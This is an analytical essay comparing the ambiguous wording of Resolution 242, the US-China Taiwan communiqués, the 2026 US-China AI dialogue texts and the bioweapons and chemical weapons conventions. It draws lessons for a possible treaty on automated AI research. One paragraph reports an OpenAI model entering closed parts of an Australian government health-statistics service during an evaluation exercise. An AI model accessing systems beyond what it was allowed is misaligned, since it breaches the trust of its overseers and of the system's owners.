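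In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. The Court relied on the ban on acquiring territory by force, which it said Israel's security concerns could not override, and on the Palestinians' right to self-determination. It did not have to decide what "territories" means without "the". Three of the dissenting judges argued jointly that the Council's framework, including Resolution 242, ties withdrawal to Israel's security. The opinion leaves very little of the legal case for keeping West Bank land without Palestinian consent. But it is advisory and does not cover the Golan, and Israel rejected it.

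### How much the wording caused

Much of the pattern of the decades of occupation that followed was visible before Caradon drafted the resolution, which makes it harder to blame the missing article. According to Lynk, the Israeli cabinet voted by ten to nine on 19 June 1967 to offer Egypt and Syria the international borders in return for peace. The offer left out Gaza, the West Bank and Jerusalem. Eight days later the cabinet and parliament voted to annex East Jerusalem, and the first settlements in the occupied territories appeared that summer. The resolution's withdrawal clause covered Sinai, the West Bank and the Golan alike. Israel eventually gave back Sinai and kept the West Bank, roughly as the June vote suggested, but it also kept the Golan, which it had offered to return.

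Lynk calls constructive ambiguity an "intriguing but shallow" explanation for the resolution's failure. He points out that the Council adopted clearly worded resolutions on Jerusalem, the Golan and the settlements in the 1970s and 1980s, and that Israel evaded or defied those too. He blames a lack of political will to enforce international law. The events of July 1967 support him, because that month's clear text would probably have led either to no resolution or to one that Israel openly refused.

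Still, Lynk himself thinks the wording's most lasting consequence was that Israel could claim to comply while it continued to occupy and settle the land. An open refusal would have done Israel more diplomatic harm. According to Rosenne, the United States also promised Israel in the 1970s that it would oppose, by vote if necessary, any attempt in the Security Council to change Resolution 242 in ways incompatible with its "original purpose". Because the parties disagreed about that purpose, and the United States has a veto, the promise made it much harder for the Council to clarify the text later.

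Still, Resolution 242 gave enemies who would not recognise each other a document they could all eventually cite. Egypt and Israel might have made peace without it, since Egypt wanted Sinai back and Israel badly wanted its strongest opponent out of the conflict. But it must have helped that both governments could present the bargain at home as carrying out a resolution they had already accepted.

In practice the ambiguity favoured Israel, even though the wording was even-handed. Israel held the land, so every year without an agreement left it in place and gave it time to build there, while its neighbours could only wait or fight. The ambiguity hurt the neighbours most because the resolution set no deadline and gave nobody the power to rule on its meaning, and a party that already has what it wants can accept those conditions for a very long time.

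Resolution 242 is an imperfect precedent for a treaty on AI, because it contains no trigger. The Council set principles for a settlement that the parties still had to negotiate, and it adopted them under the UN Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement, where its resolutions are usually recommendations. The advantage of possession would still apply to AI. If two states disagreed about whether a laboratory had reached "substantial automation", the state with the laboratory could let the research continue during the dispute. The territories occupied in 1967 did not grow during the negotiations, but an automated laboratory might advance by several generations of AI systems.

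## Two versions of one understanding: texts between the United States and China

Resolution 242 was a single text that readers interpreted differently. The United States and China have often gone further, with each government publishing their shared understanding in its own words. Sometimes they translate one document differently, and sometimes they sign nothing and each side releases its own account of a meeting. Each government can then show its public a version it likes without having to sign the other's.

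### One verb for Taiwan

When President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, the United States still recognised the Nationalist government in Taipei as the government of China. The Nationalists had retreated to Taiwan in 1949 after losing the civil war, and both they and the Communists in Beijing claimed to govern all of China, including Taiwan. Beijing wanted Washington to accept that Taiwan belonged to China. Nixon wanted better relations with Beijing as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, but he could not openly abandon an ally.

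The Shanghai Communiqué, which the two governments issued at the end of the visit, consists largely of separate statements of each side's views. In its paragraph on Taiwan, the United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and adds that it does not challenge that position. Taken literally, the acknowledgment only reports other people's opinion. It fairly described the positions of the governments in Beijing and Taipei in 1972, though nobody had asked the people of Taiwan, some of whom wanted independence.

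The Chinese version used the verb *renshi dao*, roughly "is aware that", which fits the English well. The translation changed in the communiqué that established diplomatic relations from 1 January 1979. The English text again says that the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position, but the Chinese text uses *chengren*, which can mean "acknowledge" and is also the usual diplomatic word for "recognise". The same document uses *chengren* where the United States recognises the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China, so a reader of only the Chinese text could reasonably conclude that Washington had accepted the claim to Taiwan as well.

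Senator Jacob Javits raised the difference at a hearing in February 1979. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, replied that the United States regarded the English text as binding. Under the Vienna Convention's rule for treaties in two languages, one party cannot choose the prevailing version by itself, so his reply would have done little to settle the question in court. But no court has had to decide it, and the US government treats the communiqués as statements of policy rather than treaties.

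The open wording on sovereignty came with exact commitments. Washington announced that it would break off diplomatic relations with Taipei on 1 January, give the required year's notice to end its defence treaty with Taiwan, and withdraw its remaining troops from the island within four months, and it did all three. These were major concessions, and the two governments could agree on them because neither insisted on first settling who owned Taiwan.

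### Arms sales with no end date

They also postponed the question of American arms sales to Taiwan. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, objected to the sales in December 1978 but went ahead with diplomatic relations. A few months later the US Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, under which the United States makes available the arms Taiwan needs to defend itself. It specifies that the president and Congress determine what Taiwan needs, using only their own judgement.

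In a third communiqué, on 17 August 1982, the United States stated that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan. It said the sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, leading "over a period of time, to a final resolution". The communiqué does not give a date for the final resolution or explain what it would be.

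China's foreign ministry announced the same day that the phrase implied a complete end to the sales. President Ronald Reagan signed a short secret memorandum with a very different interpretation. It made American willingness to reduce the sales depend absolutely on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution, and it tied the quantity and quality of the arms to the threat from China, so sales could rise if the threat did. A month earlier, his administration had given Taiwan's president six promises, now known as the Six Assurances. Two of them were that the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales or to consult Beijing about them.

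Reagan's reading has some support in the text, because the American promises follow a passage in which the United States welcomes China's policy of seeking a peaceful settlement. He also said publicly that he expected the policy to continue. However, an expectation is much weaker than an absolute condition, and the United States could hardly hold China to an interpretation in a memorandum that it kept secret until 2019.

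In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. The sale was hard to reconcile with a ceiling on quality, and China protested that it violated the 1982 communiqué. The dispute continues. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, noted in September that a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion. President Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip" with China, which is in tension with the assurance about not consulting Beijing.

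The governments also still argue by choosing different verbs. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that Xi, at talks in Washington in September 2026, hoped the United States would "adhere to" its position of "opposing" Taiwan independence. That wording implies that the United States already opposes it. Two months later, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Trump said that the United States "does not support" Taiwan independence. Not supporting independence, unlike opposing it, allows a government to remain neutral.

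These texts made possible more than four decades of diplomatic relations between the two countries. But the two governments never agreed on what the promise on arms sales means, and because Washington controls the sales, it has decided the meaning in practice.

### The first statements on AI

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rates the results as modest. The two sides seem to have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the American side saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on China and AI at the National Security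 Council under President Biden, recalls in Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) that American experts focused on safety and their Chinese counterparts on export controls. He is describing the other side of a negotiation, so his account may be a little unfair.

Sandia considers a November 2024 statement the most significant advance of that period. Meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording, quoted by Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The sentence is fairly clear but narrow. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning systems that might convince a president that missiles were on their way. Sandia's summary, that the leaders agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems,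 is broader than the text.

The statement also required very little change from the United States. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence is weaker than that policy, but it still has some value because a leader who wanted to automate a launch decision would now have to abandon a public position shared with the other country.

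Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When they asked which guardrails, he answered "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". Four days later, Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

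### Two accounts of the September summit

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American preparations for Xi's visit to Washington in September. After trade talks with his Chinese counterpart, he said that the new mechanism was "going to be called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The American name had changed by the end of the week. China's commerce ministry described a session of those talks as the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

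The White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Tulsa Today's reprint, *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), reproduces the AI passage in full. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September.

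| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |
| The forum | The two countries "established" the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
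| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | The countries agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that officials probably drafted them together and left each government to supply the name. The two lists differ more on Iran. The White House wrote that the country "can never have a nuclear weapon", while the Chinese ministry wrote that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. The American wording is a permanent ban and the Chinese wording refers to a promise Iran has already made, so the governments may well disagree about what Iran is allowed to do.

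The difference over the name is mostly about presentation. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because, he told reporters, it "means it's fake", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the name could matter once duties depend on it. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and few would apply it to every chatbot. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the system involved was too ordinary to count as SI. The White House made that argument difficult for itself by presenting the term as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". Even so, a treaty about the automation of AI research would have the disputed name in its trigger.

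The other two differences matter little for a meeting. A meeting in October would have satisfied "by November" but not "in November". The American text treats the dialogue as already established, while the Chinese text can be read as a plan to establish it. In a clause that started inspections, a lawyer could use either difference to delay them by several months.

The lack of a joint document is a more serious weakness. The Taiwan communiqués were at least single negotiated texts, so the argument over *chengren* concerns two versions of the same sentence. In September 2026 the governments issued separate press releases, so an interpreter who found a conflict would have no common text to help resolve it.

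Just before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Department of Justice. Afterwards he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, about sharing with China, "I'm not looking to open it up". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

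### What counts as an incident

The channel is the closest thing in these texts to a trigger. Its condition is an "incident", which neither government defined. The texts also don't say who decides whether an incident has occurred, so each government judges for itself whether something has happened that the other should hear about. Nor do they say what must follow an incident, since the governments agreed to set up the channel but did not promise to use it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted the morning after the White House announcement that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

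Later descriptions offer several possible meanings. According to Stan, the United States proposed before the summit that alerts cover AI incidents that count as national security threats. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech in New York on 10 November, spoke of a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he meant that each government would swiftly report serious incidents involving its own models. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage") describes a channel for major sudden incidents, which might again be narrower.

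A real case shows how much these versions differ. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics that were closed to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records were accessed. Bessent's wording might have required the United States to tell China, since the model was American and the intrusion arguably serious. If the channel covers only threats to national security, the United States probably would have had no such obligation. If the same model had entered a Chinese hospital system, Beijing would want an explanation within hours, while Washington might still be asking the company what had happened.

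Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the channel in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries about this sort of event. According to EconoTimes, he argues that Washington and Beijing have not agreed which incidents are serious enough to report or what each should do after a report, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident is a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line.

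A vaguely worded agreement can still impose a firm duty. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union committed to notifying each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. "Unexplained" and "could create a risk" leave plenty of room for judgement, but a government that concluded the condition was met had to report the incident. The 2026 texts contain no such duty. Without one, a channel depends on goodwill, which is scarcest in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined.

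EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had made public who would staff the channel, what threshold applied or what should happen after an alert. They do not appear to have announced these details at their next summit either.

### Shenzhen and the unwritten promise

Bessent's speech was the most detailed public account of what the dialogue might do. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's September summary listed neither topic. Bessent also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

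Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for more communication on the safety risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that the leaders also pledged more cooperation on AI. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting, so for a time the Chinese version was the only one.

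The next day Bessent described a further agreement in a television interview. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him describing at least two different promises. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that both sides agreed that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

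The first version is so broad that it would cover a drone choosing its route. The last is much weaker, because an officer could order an operation and leave every later choice to software. Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference the same day but didn't make it much clearer which version he meant.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the point about military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Experts on autonomous weapons had spent years arguing over what human control requires, and their conference ended the day after Bessent's interview without the binding rules that the United States had opposed. All this makes it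 difficult to treat Bessent's remark as a commitment.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, referred the question to the department in charge. UDN later reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing for it through their trade consultations. Even if the session went ahead, the two governments would only have met and exchanged views.

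That is nearly all the September texts require. Both governments can comply without changing anything in a laboratory or admitting visitors. The ambiguous wording on Taiwan in 1979 helped to secure exact and painful American commitments, but so far the AI texts have produced only a meeting and a promised line of communication. Inspections of automated laboratories would be far more demanding, and would require Trump to do what he said he was not looking to do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

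The two governments have therefore shown that they can agree on loose language about AI within a few months, even during a dispute over chips. Whether they would honour it once doing so became difficult is untested. The nearest evidence is the 1982 promise on arms sales. That promise did become difficult to honour, and more than forty years later each government still holds to its own reading of it.

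## Banning a purpose instead of a list: the Biological Weapons Convention

The American and Chinese texts on AI commit the two governments to very little, whereas the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, now more than 180, have given up an entire class of weapons. The Convention relies on a general-purpose criterion, a rule that bans things according to the purpose they serve. It does not define a biological weapon or name any germs. A treaty on AI research would also have to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, as the Convention has had to do for half a century.

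### Article I, phrase by phrase

In Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Biological agents are bacteria, viruses and other things that multiply inside their victims. Toxins are poisons that organisms make, including synthetic copies.

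Suppose a laboratory is developing an anthrax vaccine and keeps a few vials of a virulent strain to test it on animals. It can justify the type, because a test against a harmless strain would not show whether the vaccine works, and the quantity, because the trials need that much. Suppose instead that the laboratory holds five tonnes of the same strain as a dry powder. No animal trial could use so much, so the stock breaches Article I even if nobody has built a weapon to deliver it. A simple list of forbidden organisms would have to ban both stocks or allow both.

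A large stock can be lawful too. A factory that makes anthrax vaccine for cattle may grow a weakened strain in big tanks because it needs to make millions of doses. The permitted amount therefore depends on what the holder is doing. Five kilograms of the virulent strain would be a hard case. Goldblat (1997) points out in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the parties have never agreed how much any purpose requires.

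The words "no justification" put the burden of justification on the holder. An accuser does not have to prove that a government planned an attack, which helps because, as Goldblat observes, nobody can verify intentions. But Article I does not specify to whom the holder must give its reasons, and the Convention does not require a party to declare what it has.

The permitted purposes are "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". During the negotiations, delegates explained that "prophylactic" covers medical work such as diagnosis, treatment and immunisation. "Protective" covers masks, air filters, detectors and decontamination equipment, but not germs kept for deterrence or retaliation. Nobody explained "other peaceful purposes", though it presumably includes ordinary scientific experiments.

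The second paragraph of Article I bans any weapon, equipment or delivery system "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for other hostile purposes. When Switzerland ratified the Convention, it reserved the right to decide for itself which items fall under this paragraph. The United States objected in 1976 that no state should make that decision alone, but it did not propose who else should make it. It read the paragraph as covering items whose design shows that they could have only the banned use, and items that their makers intended to be capable of that use.

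### Why the drafters avoided a list

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, and most delegations had little enthusiasm for a separate ban until President Nixon renounced biological weapons that November. The Soviet Union suddenly reversed its position in March 1971, according to Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a history written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In August the two superpowers introduced identical drafts, and in December the General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none, with one abstention.

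The British draft already banned agents by type, quantity and purpose. This approach made sense because the organisms used in weapons are the same ones that doctors study, and even botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest poisons known, has medical and cosmetic uses. It also suited the treaty's aim, because a list drawn up in 1971 could not have included dangers that emerged later. According to Goldblat, the negotiators worried less about an immediate danger than about scientific advances that might later make biological weapons attractive to armies.

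In 1972, the year the Convention opened for signature, researchers in California first joined DNA from different organisms in a test tube. The parties did not have to amend the Convention to cover genetically engineered organisms, because Article I applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". They confirmed this at the Review Conferences of 1980 and 1986.

Review Conferences, which take place about every five years, have also addressed a gap in Article I, which does not mention the use of biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned use, but in 1996 Iran proposed amending the Convention to ban it too. Many governments feared that one amendment would invite others, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so the ban might have differed between parties. The Conference instead declared that any use inconsistent with peaceful purposes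 would violate the Convention. Under the Vienna rules, an interpreter can treat such declarations as later agreement between the parties on what their treaty means.

Banning a purpose still works for new agents. In August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current talks on strengthening the Convention, drew delegates' attention to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Article I applied to those viruses as soon as they existed, because it doesn't rely on a list of agents.

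These decisions were easier to reach because no government would publicly claim a right to engineered plague. The Review Conferences have done much less to settle how far a government may go in the name of defence, where several governments have programmes to protect.

### A ban with nobody to check it

The Convention does not provide for inspections. Goldblat explains that the negotiators thought biological weapons too unpredictable to be of much use in combat, so a party that cheated would gain little. A party that suspects another can consult it under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. A proposal for the Council's permanent members to waive their veto over investigations failed during the negotiations.

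The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, expanded its weapons programme at about the time it signed. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat as a civilian cover for military research. According to Rissanen, the programme at its height involved hundreds of facilities and up to 60,000 people, and turned smallpox, plague and anthrax into weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city, killing at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in March 1980, while the first Review Conference was meeting. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Consultations did not resolve the dispute, and scientists who examined the Soviet account disagreed about it for years. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the biological weapons programme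 had existed and banned further work. Russia, Britain and the United States then arranged visits to one another's laboratories, but the visits stopped in 1994 before anyone had seen the military sites.

The treaty's open wording was not to blame for this. Tonnes of weaponised smallpox breach Article I on any reading, and the Soviet government never claimed otherwise. It lied about the facts, and it could have broken a precise list that named smallpox just as easily in secret.

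Iraq, which signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, shows how useful the loose quantity test can be when inspectors have access. After the Gulf War, the Security Council sent inspectors with much stronger powers than the Convention provides. They found that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but the hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. The inspectors did not need an agreed threshold to see that this explanation failed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons.

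The lack of a body to rule on accusations also harms states that may be innocent. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin, "yellow rain", for use in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Several laboratories could not confirm the early test results, and some respected scientists concluded that the yellow material was largely the droppings of wild bees. In 1997 Cuba alleged that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest. Of the twelve states that reported their views after a consultative meeting, nine found that the evidence did not support Cuba's allegation, while China and Vietnam thought no definite conclusion was possible.

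No party made a formal complaint to the Security Council until October 2022, when Russia alleged that the United States was running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. Three members voted against it and ten abstained, so the proposal failed and the Council made no finding on the facts.

### A copy of a germ bomb

In the United States, a dispute over biodefence depended much more on the convention's wording. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times disclosed three secret projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested copies of a Soviet-designed bomblet for spreading germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had grown harmless bacteria in it. It also planned to make a genetically modified anthrax strain, like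 one Russian scientists had reported, to test whether the American vaccine would stop it.

The government replied that all three projects were defensive and therefore lawful. This is a good argument for the anthrax strain, since using a small amount of a dangerous organism to test a vaccine is very close to what ordinary vaccine laboratories do. It is weaker for the bomblet, because the exception for protective purposes appears in the paragraph on agents and toxins but not in the one on weapons and delivery.

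Much depends on what "designed" refers to. If it refers to the builders' intention, this bomblet was not designed for a hostile purpose, because they wanted to measure a threat. If it refers to the object, a device for scattering germs over an enemy has a hostile design no matter who copies it. The American objection to Switzerland supports the stricter reading, since it is clear from a germ bomblet's design that it could have no other use. In the same objection, the United States said that no state should decide such questions alone, but it decided this one alone and in secret.

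This does not make the projects comparable to Biopreparat. But often only the people who run a programme can tell what it is for, and a rival who learned of the bomblet from a newspaper would have had little reason to believe the explanation.

### The protocol that would have added inspections

In the 1990s, the parties tried to add the verification measures that the convention lacked. A group of experts identified 21 possible measures, from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting facilities. In 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol, and the group began work in January 1995. Under its mandate, the group was to consider definitions and objective criteria, including lists of agents and threshold quantities, where relevant to specific measures.

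Russia pressed hard for the protocol to define terms such as "biological weapon" and to set threshold quantities for listed agents. It argued that inspectors could not apply a binding treaty without objective standards. This concern was reasonable, because an inspector who finds two kilograms of a pathogen needs some way to judge whether that is too much. Otherwise each visit may end in an argument about whether the amount is justified. Goldblat, who was not defending Russian interests, also thought that the parties would eventually have to define the forbidden items more clearly.

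Most Western delegations, and many others, feared that such lists would narrow the ban. If a protocol set a limit of one kilogram for a listed agent, a government with 900 grams could claim to be within its rights whatever it wanted the agent for. An unlisted agent might look lawful in any amount. Thresholds also work poorly for bacteria, because a culture that doubles every half hour grows about a millionfold in ten hours if its nutrients last. A laboratory could be below the limit when the inspectors left and far above it the next day. And after Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive weapons program in violation of the convention, many delegates had reason to wonder why Russia wanted a permitted quantity.

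Negotiators still used the lists to help decide which facilities a government had to declare, while Article I continued to define what was lawful.

Meanwhile the draft became less ambitious, apparently by accident. In *Article IX*, Kenyon, Pearson and Sims compared the draft's article on a new international organisation with the corresponding article on chemical weapons. An early version had included a bracketed reference to verifying compliance among the organisation's tasks, but this disappeared during 1998. They thought it was probably removed because of a separate dispute about technical cooperation, and that nobody had gone back to the paragraph afterwards.

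In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a 210-page compromise text that provided for mandatory declarations, including of biodefence work, random visits, and investigations of alleged violations. Most delegations welcomed it. On 25 July the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not deter violators or increase confidence in compliance, and that it would put legitimate commercial and biodefence secrets at risk. The talks collapsed. In December, two hours before a Review Conference was due to end, the United States proposed terminating the negotiating group's mandate, and the other parties suspended the meeting for a year to avoid complete failure.

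The American criticism had some substance. Rissanen notes that negotiators never expected the protocol to catch violations as reliably as the nuclear and chemical treaties do, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of an agent quickly and destroy it within hours. But in practice, the alternative to the protocol was no inspections. The disclosure of the bomblet six weeks later also helped explain why the United States did not want to declare its biodefence work.

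### The talks in 2026

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when the ninth Review Conference created a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group can recommend binding measures, but it decides by consensus. Its main recommendation on verification will probably be to create another working group. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which delegates have since revised, would have the new group develop "concrete compliance and verification measures" and report to the eleventh Review Conference. That conference is due in 2032, although the parties could call a special one earlier.

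Members of the new group also disagreed about what verification should cover. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), one of the researcher Richard Guthrie's daily reports, describes an American proposal in February to limit verification to Articles I and II, which ban possessing biological weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations wanted verification to apply more widely, and some wanted to include Article X, which promises cooperation in peaceful biology. Guthrie adds that diplomats rarely mention the general-purpose criterion directly, although the whole Convention depends on it.

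In August, a Dutch facilitator proposed a compromise based on Article I to delegates who could not agree on what verification should cover. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, his text follows the article's structure, with one item on prohibited activities, one on agents and toxins "including quantities", and one on equipment and means of delivery. He explained that he had tried not to prescribe too much of what the experts should discuss. The wording was close to what the delegates' governments had accepted in 1971, and nobody objected when the chair asked whether everyone could live with it.

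A small ambiguity in the strict sense also came up at the same session. Earlier Review Conferences had encouraged parties to report on cooperation "at least biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates compared the text in the other five official languages, which all referred to every other year. The comparison settled the question quickly because nobody had a stake in the answer.

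By the end of August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. The remaining disputes are old and serious, including those over export controls and the role of consensus. The United States has questioned the references to "legally-binding" measures, and Iran and Russia have objected in several sessions. The agreed paragraphs are provisional and lapse if the whole report fails. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session before the mandate expires is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

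### The same criterion with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, starts from almost the same rule. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities consistent with that purpose. But it adds many detailed provisions for carrying out the rule. According to Tuzmukhamedov's introduction for the United Nations' law library, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, the whole Biological Weapons Convention is barely half as long as the single article that sets up the chemical treaty's organisation.

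| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ban | By type, quantity and purpose | By type, quantity and purpose |
| Lists | None | Three schedules of chemicals |
| Declarations | Voluntary in law, and many states do not make them | Compulsory, with quantities for listed chemicals |
| Inspections | None | Routine visits, and challenge inspections at a party's request |
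| Body that examines compliance | None of its own; complaints go to the Security Council | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules group chemicals by the risk they pose and by how much industry needs them. Nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, are in Schedule 1, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A government must declare any factory that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year.

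These numbers determine what governments report and where inspectors go, not what counts as a chemical weapon. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules because industry uses so much of it, but a barrel of it dropped on a town is a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attack was still illegal under the general-purpose criterion, and the parties added these agents to Schedule 1 the following year. This arrangement avoids what the critics of Russia's proposal feared, because a chemical weapon is illegal even if the lists are out of date and omit it.

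Inspectors have verified the destruction of every stockpile declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Inspectors have had less success with governments that hide or deny their weapons. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined the treaty in 2013, and no party has ever requested a challenge inspection. The British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* accused Russia of repeatedly using Novichok and of systematically using riot control agents in Ukraine. Russia denies such charges. The riot control accusation again depends on purpose, since the treaty lets police use tear gas on a crowd but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

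### Would the criterion work for automated research?

Part of this applies quite well to AI. A clause that covered the automation of AI research "by whatever technique" would serve the same purpose as the convention's "whatever their origin or method of production". It would still apply if laboratories replaced today's language models with something quite different, whereas a list of named systems or methods might be obsolete within a year.

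The purpose test does not carry over to "substantial automation", which depends on the extent of a lawful activity. Suppose AI systems do a tenth of the research in one laboratory and nine tenths in another. Both laboratories use automation to build better AI systems, which the imagined treaty does not forbid, so their purpose cannot show whether either has reached the trigger.

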